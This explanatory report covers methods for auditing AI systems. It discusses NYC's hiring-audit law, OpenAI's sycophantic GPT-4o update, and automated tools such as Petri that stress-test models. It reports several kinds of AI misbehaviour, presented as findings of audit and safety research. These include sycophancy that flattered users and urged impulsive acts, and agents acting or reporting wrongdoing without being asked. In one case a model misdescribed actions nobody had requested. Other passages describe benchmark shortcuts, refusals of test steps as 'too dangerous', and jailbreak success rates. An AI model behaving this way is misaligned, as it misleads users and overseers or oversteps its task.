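# Combining automated measurement and human judgement in AI audits, and what automated auditing misses

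## What AI audits are and what evidence they use

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system (the target system), or of claims about it, against stated criteria. Companies audit their own products before release, regulators check them against the law, and researchers, journalists and ordinary users test them from outside, often without the developer's consent.

AI auditing is older than today's AI. In 1960 American Airlines developed SABRE, a program travel agents used to book flights. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept dropping out of its search results, and they gathered data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias". In Penn Engineering's interview *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, counts this among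 the earliest known AI audits.

Definitions of "AI audit" differ mostly in how much access the auditor has. Metaxa describes auditors who cannot see inside the system, so they feed it inputs, measure the outputs and infer how it works. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe outside experts who use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against standards. Both count as audits under the broad definition, but they produce quite different evidence.

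### The parts of an audit

Any audit has a claim, a criterion, evidence, an auditor and a conclusion. A study by Metaxa's group illustrates all five. The claim was that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude give correct information about abortion law, which their users tend to assume. The criterion was the actual law across the United States, which the researchers compiled into a data set covering types of procedure, limits by week of pregnancy, and exceptions. The evidence was thousands of chatbot answers to questions that real people might ask. The auditor was a university laboratory with no privileged access. The conclusion was that accuracy averaged about 78% across the 50 states, ranging from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont. Accuracy was generally lower where the law was more restrictive, a pattern that could not be seen from the average alone.

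Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for checking whether a specific statement is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. They use "evaluation" for the broader task of measuring or characterising the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Audits usually involve both.

The choice of criterion can decide an audit's result. The international standards body ISO, in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), allows criteria as different as published standards, legal requirements and an organisation's own policies. The best-known dispute over a criterion in AI concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared how often the tool wrongly marked defendants of different races as likely reoffenders, and found a higher rate for Black defendants. The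 developer replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning roughly that a given score implied the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, take the dispute as evidence that auditors can analyse the same data and reach opposite conclusions if nobody has settled the criterion first. They add that the problem is worse for safety than for fairness, because much safety work still relies on the view that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

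Who conducts an audit affects what evidence is available and how far others will believe the conclusion. In an internal audit, an organisation examines its own system. Its staff have the deepest access, down to the training data, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to find these audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. In an external audit, an independent firm, a regulator or a research group examines the system, with access that ranges from confidential records to only the public product. In a user-led audit, the people who use a system notice, test and report its failures. Shen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Everyday algorithm auditing* that these users find harms that other auditors struggle to detect, because users bring their own experience and know the setting where the system operates.

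How strong an audit's conclusion is depends on the assumptions behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make those assumptions explicit. These range from levels at which auditors rely heavily on information from the company to one at which auditors could rule out serious deception by it. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Even a strong conclusion has no effect by itself, because audits produce information that regulators, courts or citizens must then understand and use, as Diakopoulos (2026) stresses in *Auditing AI Behavior*.

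### Two distinctions about evidence

Quantitative evidence consists of counts, rates or scores. Qualitative evidence comes from interpreting cases, conversations, documents or people's accounts. Software and people each produce both kinds, so the distinction between quantitative and qualitative evidence is separate from the one between automated and human work.

| | Quantitative evidence | Qualitative evidence |
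|---|---|---|
| **Automated** | A benchmark score: software runs the target system through a fixed set of tasks and counts the successes | An AI model summarises transcripts and describes the patterns that recur in them |
| **Human** | People rate the system's outputs on a scale, for example from "none" to "severe" | An expert reads one conversation closely and explains what went wrong |

In this report, a transcript is the full record of a conversation or of an agent's actions. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal. Automated auditing is any audit in which software or AI models produce the tests, judge the results, or both. In some newer forms, an AI model called an auditor agent plans and conducts the test conversations.

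One large study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used three of the four cells. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A scoring model, meaning an AI model that labels or grades behaviour, rated the relevant conversations on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". AI models also described what had happened in the conversations, and the researchers clustered these descriptions and had a model summarise them. People rated a set of conversations to check the scoring model, and more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of the human rating. This suggests that the model rarely made gross errors, but the test is lenient for a four-step scale because "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement.

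For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues began by closely reading hundreds of records of agents working on benchmarks and sorting the problems they found into types. Some agents had passed a test by a shortcut, such as copying the fix for a software bug from the project's own history. Others had failed because a tool was missing. A pass rate cannot distinguish a shortcut from real skill, or a missing tool from real inability. This is a problem of validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure.

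In practice an audit often moves between the cells several times. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which the scores were unexpectedly low. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found that the agent had sometimes declined to carry out key steps because it considered them "too dangerous", so the score had measured willingness as well as ability. To see how common this was, they used software to search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", and it found a few cases. When they read the transcripts again, they saw that models also refused in words that were not on the list. Automating a count does not fix a poor interpretation behind it, such as a word list that misses some refusals.

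### Rare harms and nuanced harms

The harm rate is the share of uses, under stated conditions, in which a defined harm occurs. It can vary widely with the conditions. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. A single rate for all of a chatbot's conversations would therefore depend mostly on the mix of topics.

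A rare harm is one so infrequent that a test of ordinary size will probably contain no case of it. For example, a coding agent hardly ever deletes a customer's database, but anyone who sees the record of it can recognise the harm.

A nuanced harm is one that can be recognised only with knowledge of the context, the person affected or the course of the interaction. For example, a chatbot might tell a user that their partner is "toxic" and that they should leave. This may be sensible advice for someone who has described years of abuse, but the same words may do real damage to someone who has described one quarrel at the end of a bad week. Nuanced harms need not be rare.

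Some harms are both rare and hard to recognise from part of a conversation. Sharma and colleagues rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a random sample of 500 conversations has about a two-in-three chance of containing no such case, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000. In one pattern, the assistant confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, treating technical glitches and ordinary events at work as proof, but a single reply of "you're absolutely right" looks harmless. Even the full transcript doesn't show what the user did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm.

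Rarity and nuance probably overlap because these harms need a particular sort of user and a conversation that escalates in a particular way. That combination is uncommon, and a reviewer has to know about it to see the harm. An auditor therefore has to examine very many cases, which favours automation, but recognising the harm takes slow, informed reading, which is hard to do in bulk.

### How well a detector works

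A detector is anything that sorts cases into "harm" and "no harm", such as a keyword search, a scoring model or a human reviewer. The table below uses invented numbers for 100 conversations, 10 of which contain a real harm.

| | Real harm | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Three measures come out of it:

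- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of real harms that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are real harms: 8 of 17, or about 47%.

Precision depends on how common the harm is, even if the detector stays the same. In the same illustration, suppose the harm occurs once in 1,000 conversations and the detector runs on 100,000 of them. It flags 80 of the 100 real harms, but with a false-positive rate of 10%, it also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless conversations. Precision drops to about 0.8%, so a reviewer would read roughly 126 flagged conversations for every real harm.

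Published checks often cover only one of these measures. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that evaluates agents, reports a manual check of a sample of the records that an AI tool had flagged. This check can estimate precision but not sensitivity, because any harms the tool missed are in the records it did not flag. Sharma and colleagues reported sensitivity for their first screening step, which kept almost 90% of the conversations with at least moderate signs of a problem. Losing the other tenth or so before the main rating would tend to make the final rates too low, although false positives in that rating could raise them.

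Whether missed harms or false alarms matter more depends on the audit. For an agent that deletes databases, Kirgis and colleagues advise designing the search to miss as little as possible, since false alarms will be easy to dismiss by hand. That advice is harder to follow for a nuanced harm, where an expert may have to read for an hour to dismiss each false alarm. Sensitivity matters most when a test finds no harm, because a detector with low sensitivity can produce that result whether or not the harm is there.

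### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are increasingly expected to undergo outside audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. However, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. The records are also becoming too long for people to read in full. A single agent's run can extend to thousands of actions and millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. When CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, searched for cheating on its evaluations, it found it infeasible to review every transcript by hand and used AI reviewers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician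 who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

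## Planning how numbers and human judgement will be combined

An auditor who has both records to count and people to question must decide which to use first and which questions each will be used to answer. Social scientists call this mixed methods research. *Guiding Principles for Mixed Methods Research in Software Engineering* (Storey, Hoda and colleagues, 2025) defines it as research that collects, analyses and integrates quantitative and qualitative data to address one problem. Combining two sets of quantitative data does not qualify. Third Bit's online lesson *Mixed Methods* points out that a study joining server logs to a survey on a five-point scale has two quantitative sources, neither of which can explain why a pattern exists.

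The team has to plan how to combine numbers and human judgement before it collects the data. Third Bit warns that researchers often add interviews after seeing the numbers, to explain away inconvenient results. Interviews designed at that point tend to confirm the interpretation the team already prefers.

### Three designs, tried on one chatbot

Suppose an electricity company wants to know whether its customer-service chatbot treats customers in a demeaning way. (The company and every figure about it, here and below, are invented for illustration.)

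If nobody yet knows what the harm looks like, the auditors should begin by talking to people and reading transcripts. They interview 20 customers who complained, talk to the staff who take over failed chats, and read 150 transcripts. They find that when customers who are behind on their bills ask for a payment plan, the chatbot sometimes lectures them on budgeting before it answers, though it is never rude. The auditors define this behaviour, and readers find it in 60 of a random sample of 2,000 payment conversations, or 3%. Without the interviews, the auditors would probably have searched for insults and reported a rate near zero. With this order, however, the count covers only harms that turned up early on, and the interviews reached nobody who suffered without complaining.

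Starting with counts suits auditors who have plentiful records and expect the harm to show up in them. Here they find that most customers abandon 11% of their chats, but those who seem to be writing in a second language abandon 24%. These customers might have harder problems, or they might just prefer the telephone. The auditors read 60 of the abandoned chats, call some of the customers, and learn that the chatbot keeps repeating its question in ever simpler words, as if to a small child. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) follows the same order. It first measures disparities across everyday activities, then examines whether the size of a disparity captures which cases people would prioritise. Starting with counts misses harms that don't affect the chosen count, such as the humiliation of a customer who stays in the chat because he needs the refund.

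Auditors can also run the automated and human parts at the same time to test each against the other. For example, a scoring model rates 5,000 of the chatbot's conversations and labels 0.4% of them demeaning, while a separate team that doesn't know this figure interviews 30 customers, nine of whom describe being talked down to. Social scientists call this triangulation. Agreement would have raised confidence in both results. When the results conflict, Third Bit advises treating the conflict as a finding and asking whether the two methods measured the same thing and reached the same people. The 30 customers volunteered, so their answers can't be used to estimate the rate among all customers. But the auditors can run the scoring model on the nine customers' own conversations. If it flags most of them, the choice of interviewees probably explains the gap. If it flags none, the model or its definition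 of "demeaning" is probably missing something.

One kind of evidence can depend heavily on the other, as in an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that Richard describes in *Quantitative and Qualitative Methods*. Congress had asked GAO why some judges allowed far more disability claims than others. GAO's staff began with interviews, documents and visits to hearings, and learned that the benefits agency assigned cases at random among the judges in an area. Judges in the same place therefore saw similar cases, which made a statistical comparison much more informative. Agency officials suggested that differences in case complexity explained the spread. GAO tested this with a model of individual claims and estimated that a typical claim's chance of success still varied by 46 percentage points depending on the judge.

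The interviews also changed how GAO interpreted its model. Claimants with a representative succeeded at 2.9 times the rate of those without one. Officials said that representatives are paid only if the claimant wins, so they tend to pick strong cases, which could help explain the higher success rate. This is plausible, but the explanation came from the agency under audit, and Richard reports no separate test of it.

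### From "demeaning treatment" to a number

Every one of these designs involves a count at some stage, and somebody has to decide what to count. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem, because the things people want to measure are abstract and contested, much like "democracy" or "ideology". They adapt a framework from the social sciences with four levels:

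- The **background concept** is everything that people might mean by the term.
- The **systematised concept** is an explicit definition, tied to things that someone can observe.
- The **instrument** is the procedure for observing them, such as guidelines for readers, a scoring model or a rule for adding up.
- The **measurement** is the number that comes out.

Their running example is text that demeans social groups. They first choose which groups to cover, then draw on research in sociolinguistics and other fields for patterns that mark such text, such as likening a group to animals, objects or a disease. Readers count each pattern in each output, and the sum is the measurement. The table shows the same steps for the chatbot.

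| Level | In the chatbot audit | One way to lose validity |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | "Demeaning treatment" of customers | The auditors consult only the company about what the term covers |
| Systematised concept | A reply that comments on the customer's character or habits when they asked for a service, explains what they have already shown they understand, or blames their problem on age, disability or language | The list omits a pattern that customers would recognise at once |
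| Instrument | Readers mark each conversation, which counts if any pattern occurs at least once | Readers see single replies, so they cannot tell what the customer had already understood |
| Measurement | 36 of 1,200 conversations, or 3% | The sample leaves out abandoned chats |

A small change in the instrument can greatly change the measured rate. If a conversation counted only when the patterns occurred at least twice, the same readers might find 11 cases instead of 36, and the rate would fall to 0.9% even though the chatbot had not changed.

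Researchers in machine learning often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both relied on crowdworkers who were given only a loose definition of a stereotype and had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one. They may have decided differently, and the score combines their answers.

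A written definition also lets more people take part, because many customers who couldn't criticise a scoring model's code could say what is wrong with the list in the table. In Wallach and colleagues' example, people with disabilities might point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational", which an auditor looking for hostile language would be unlikely to think of.

Wallach and colleagues then offer several ways to check a measure. The weakest is to ask whether it looks reasonable, which they call "inherently subjective" and want supported by other evidence. For the chatbot, the auditors could check whether conversations with high scores lead to more complaints. They could also compare the scores with a measure of hostility. If the two are almost identical, the scores may only reflect angry exchanges, many of which involve an angry customer and a polite chatbot. Finally, the auditors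 should ask what the company will do with the number. A chatbot trained to avoid any mention of disability would score well, but it would be useless to a customer who needs to report that she has a ventilator at home before a planned power cut.

### When two rates can be compared

Now suppose the company releases a new version of the chatbot and the rate falls from 3% to 2%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such a comparison to be meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. The paper discusses the attack success rate, the usual measure in red teaming, in which testers attack a system to draw out undesirable behaviour.

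Published comparisons can fail the first condition badly. One research team reported that its method of getting past a model's safeguards worked for 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for a rival method. But the team had picked the most promising of 392 responses per request for its own method, and used a single response for the rival. If each response has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues put unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more varied. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 more elaborate methods on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeated tries may explain much of the elaborate methods' apparent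 success.

Test questions can also fail to represent the harm they are meant to test for. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test. They judged that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high "attack success rate" on such requests is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

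Even with good questions and a fair number of tries, errors by the scoring model can create a difference where none exists. On average, the measured rate is:

measured rate = (sensitivity × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which systems A and B both truly fail half the time, and the scoring model labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly but reports a failure rate of 46% for A and 60% for B. Its sensitivity is therefore 76% and its false-positive rate 16% on A's outputs, compared with 90% and 30% on B's. In a similar case from practice, researchers who tested Claude 2.1 noticed that their judges often mistook one of its distinctive safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

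The scoring model therefore has to be checked on both the old and new versions of the chatbot. If the new version surrounds its lectures with apologies, the scoring model may miss more of the lectures, and that alone could explain the fall from 3% to 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the scoring model's performance separately for each target system.

### An audit made only of numbers: New York's hiring law

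New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes a formula and leaves most of the rest of the audit open. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must commission an independent "bias audit" every year and publish a summary. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out the calculation in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

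impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

For tools that score candidates, auditors use the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate. They must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. DCWP's example has 2,571 applicants in 14 combined groups, four of which appear below.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
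|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

For Native American women, the ratio is 41.2 ÷ 52.2, or 0.789. That is just under 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule" that US federal agencies use as a rough sign of discrimination. Auditors may leave out of the ratio calculation any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, here fewer than 52 people. An auditor could therefore exclude Native American women, the only group in the example with a ratio below 0.8. The published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate and justify the exclusion, so a determined reader could work out the ratio.

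There is a good statistical reason for the exclusion. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, their ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. But with a group this small, an auditor could read all ten rejected applications in an afternoon and ask why the tool turned each one down, though the rule does not require it.

The law also lets auditors mostly decide for themselves how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. It sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose authors have carried out bias tests themselves, argues that a purely mathematical view of bias is not enough to capture its effects or prevent discrimination.

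Later studies found problems that arise well before anyone applies the formula. In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the legally required notices to candidates. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, by judging how much weight the output carries in their decisions, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law or didn't have to publish one.

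Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours tracking down 116 published audits. They compiled the figures into a data set, and a reading group read the documents for problems that the figures would not show. Of the audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. In 83%, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and sometimes for most. One audit used a random-number function to generate scores for fake applicants.

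To see how much the missing data could matter, Gerchick and colleagues asked what would happen if all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group. The group's selection rate must then lie between two bounds:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

DCWP's example gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84, with 170 of 390 selected, but this excludes 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. Including them could put the ratio anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on which groups they belong to. Across the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if the unknown applicants could have any mix of groups. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this assumption is extreme. The share falls to 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

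Pooling is harder to correct for, because an employer may rely on an audit that combines data from several companies and kinds of job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 60 men and 40 women for the first job, and 40 men and 60 women for the second. The pooled ratio of selection rates is 1.00, but the ratio within each job is 0.67. Pooling may be relevant to a Stanford study which showed that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

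Enforcement didn't make up for these gaps. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's work, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The review called enforcement "ineffective". DCWP accepted most of the recommendations and agreed, where appropriate, to interview people and watch demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

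### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The New York audits mostly lacked qualitative evidence. OpenAI had such evidence about an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, but released the update despite it. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

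OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before launch. Automated evaluations on fixed sets of questions "generally looked good", including those that tested behaviour. The small share of users given the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with everyone else's, seemed to like it. Safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

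OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI then had to choose between following the good metrics and following what it describes as "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model because users had reacted well to it, and later called this "the wrong call".

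The A/B test was probably a poor way to evaluate this update. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this helped make the model sycophantic, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The A/B test relied on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well on the test, so the result gave little independent evidence that the update was good for them.

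OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the launch to limit the damage, and the full return to the earlier version took about a day. It also promised to add evaluations for sycophancy, give spot checks more weight, and sometimes invite volunteers to test a model before launch. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a qualitative signal, and "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

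The company that made the mistake wrote this account in hindsight. The account does not show how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, so we cannot tell whether they were perceptive or object to something at every launch.

### A rule for disagreement

OpenAI's staff had to decide how much weight to give a vague warning when the update was ready and the metrics were good, which is a bad time to make that decision. Auditors can make it in advance by writing down what will happen if the reviewers' judgement conflicts with the numbers. The rule needs to cover what triggers further inquiry, who decides, and what a qualitative finding can block. The table gives one version for the chatbot, and its time limit is only an example.

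| Situation | What happens next | Can it block the release? |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers are good, but a reviewer is uneasy and can't say why | Two colleagues spend up to three days reading transcripts and testing the chatbot to find the cause | No, unless they find a specific problem |
| The numbers are good, but a reviewer describes a harmful behaviour, with transcripts, that no existing measure covers | The auditors define the behaviour and test for it | Yes, until the result is in |
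| The numbers are bad, but reviewers see no problem | Reviewers read the flagged cases to find out whether the measure is wrong | Yes, until they can explain the result |

The second row follows most directly from the GPT-4o case. A good score shouldn't clear a concern it doesn't measure. The third row holds favourable human judgements to the same standard, because a company that wants to launch will be tempted to trust its reviewers only when they are reassuring. For a severe harm, one confirmed transcript may be enough to stop a release. A later section explains how much a single failure can prove.

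A named person who is not responsible for the launch date should make the decision and record the reasons. Gerchick and colleagues found that, without such guidelines, auditors and vendors drew their own, sometimes very broad, conclusions from the New York bias audits. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any standard.

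It is less clear that the rule would have stopped the GPT-4o update. The testers' unease would have fallen under the first row, and a few days of reading might have revealed the flattery, especially since staff already knew sycophancy was a risk. But the readers might have concluded, as some testers did, only that the tone had changed a little.

The obvious objection to letting reviewers' impressions delay a release is that impressions are unreliable. Reviewers often disagree, their moods vary, and some will dislike any change to a product they know well. If a company updates its model every few months, somebody could be uneasy each time, and letting that unease hold up a launch would delay useful improvements. Staff who oppose a release for other reasons could also easily delay it by saying they are uneasy.

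This is a serious objection to giving reviewers a veto, but the rule doesn't give them one. A vague impression leads only to a short search with a fixed end. To block anything, reviewers must describe a behaviour and provide transcripts of it. The objection also assumes that the numbers don't depend on impressions, but they usually do. The A/B test that persuaded OpenAI was largely a tally of users' impressions. Aggregating them removed much of the random variation between people, but not the liking for flattery that many users shared.

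False alarms still waste time, and nobody can estimate how much from a single episode. Companies could estimate this by logging every flag a reviewer raises, what the follow-up found, and what happened after release. After a couple of dozen releases, they would have a rough idea of how often a comment like "slightly off" came before a real fault, and could shorten or lengthen the three days accordingly.

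## How automated audits with AI agents work

To test whether the electricity company's chatbot lectures customers, the auditors could have staff pose as customers in debt. One person might hold 30 of these conversations a day, and would have to repeat them for every new version of the chatbot. Since October 2025, auditors have been able to hand this work to Petri, a free tool in which one AI model conducts the test conversations and another grades them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built Petri because there were more behaviours worth testing than people could test by hand. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

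### The auditing loop

Petri works from seed instructions, which are short, plain-language descriptions of what to test. A seed for the chatbot might read, "Pose as a customer who is two months behind, ask for a payment plan, and see whether the chatbot comments on your spending." A person writes the seeds, and their choices limit which situations the audit covers. If no seed involves a customer writing in a second language, the audit produces no evidence about those customers. Anthropic advises drafting many ideas and trying them on a few models, including older ones that misbehave more readily, to see which ideas are informative. This saves effort but could lead auditors to discard a scenario that only a newer model would fail.

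The auditor agent then plans the conversation and sets up the scenario. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and invents tools for the target to use. When the target looks up the customer's account, the auditor agent makes up the record. It also plays the customer, decides how hard to push and when to stop, and can roll the conversation back to an earlier point to try another approach. Because it bases the customer in debt on its training, it may write a tidy paragraph where a real customer would type four words and give up, so the audit can miss harms that depend on how people really write.

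Next, a scoring model reads the finished transcript and grades it from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy. Whoever chooses the dimensions decides what can count as a problem. A lecture on budgeting is neither deceptive nor sycophantic, so the chatbot could score well on both while demeaning its customers. The scoring model can also misjudge behaviour that the dimensions do cover.

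Finally, people read the transcripts with the highest scores. They have to choose which score to rank by and how far down the list to read, and they will probably never see a harm that the scoring model rated as ordinary conversation. They should use what they learn to write the next set of seeds, because the transcripts often show that the auditor agent misunderstood the instruction or did something no real user would do.

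### Fixed benchmarks and Bloom

A fixed benchmark makes it easy to compare models, but it covers only the situations its designers wrote down, and it can't follow up on an odd answer. OpenAI's fixed question sets didn't reveal that the GPT-4o update was sycophantic. An auditor agent could have continued the conversation and checked whether the flattery grew.

The drawback of this flexibility is that two models given the same seed have different conversations. If one asks a clarifying question and the other doesn't, the auditor agent will respond differently, so part of any difference in the models' scores may come from the auditor agent's choices.

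Anthropic's other open tool, Bloom, tests one behaviour in depth. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios to bring it out, then measures how often and how strongly it appears. Petri suits auditors who don't yet know what is wrong with a model, and once they find something, they can use Bloom to examine it more closely. For the chatbot, the auditors might discover the lectures with Petri, then have Bloom vary the size of the debt, the customer's tone and the reason for the missed payment. Bloom's results depend on how well the researcher has described the behaviour. The two tools have worked together since May 2026, as Anthropic announced when it released Petri 3.0.

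### What these audits have found

In the October 2025 pilot, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for misaligned behaviour, at about 0.15, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored slightly higher. The highest averages, for models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, were about 0.42 to 0.44. Average scores for deceiving the user were all below about 0.08.

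These scores can help rank models tested on the same seeds, but they don't measure how often a model will lie to a customer. The seeds deliberately create temptations that are uncommon in ordinary use, and the average depends on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour at all. If another 111 seeds were added in which the target had no opportunity to deceive anyone, every model's deception score would fall by about half, although no model had changed.

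The pilot's most informative result came from reading transcripts. Some models, acting as agents inside invented companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic then varied the scenario one feature at a time and found that models reported less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that these models were following the pattern of a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. A count of whistleblowing attempts alone would have supported a more favourable interpretation of the models' behaviour.

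Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) raised the number of seeds to 181, adding situations such as several AI agents colluding, or a model learning something confidential that could clear another person's name. Two auditor agents from different companies each ran every seed, and three scoring models graded each of the resulting 362 transcripts per target. Using several models makes the result less dependent on one model's quirks or its preference for models from its own family. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and newer models generally did better than their predecessors. Grok 4 had an elevated score for deceiving users because, in the transcripts, it took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when questioned.

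Anthropic developed Petri and used it to audit its own models. In May 2026 it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, so that others would see the results as neutral. The handover helps with credibility, but a developer that runs Petri in-house still chooses which seed instructions to use and which results to publish.

### How often auditor agents find a known fault

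An audit of a real model can't show what it missed, because nobody has a full list of the model's faults. Researchers therefore train faults into models and see whether an auditor agent finds them.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three agents built for this purpose. One of them, the investigator, could talk to the target model, analyse data and use tools that examine the model's internal workings. It had to find the root cause of the target's strange behaviour, which is harder than noticing a symptom. Under realistic conditions, it succeeded 13% of the time when working alone and 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. A second agent, designed to search broadly, held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten implanted behaviours. The success rate of AI auditors thus depends heavily on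 whether they have to explain a fault or just notice it, and on how many attempts they get.

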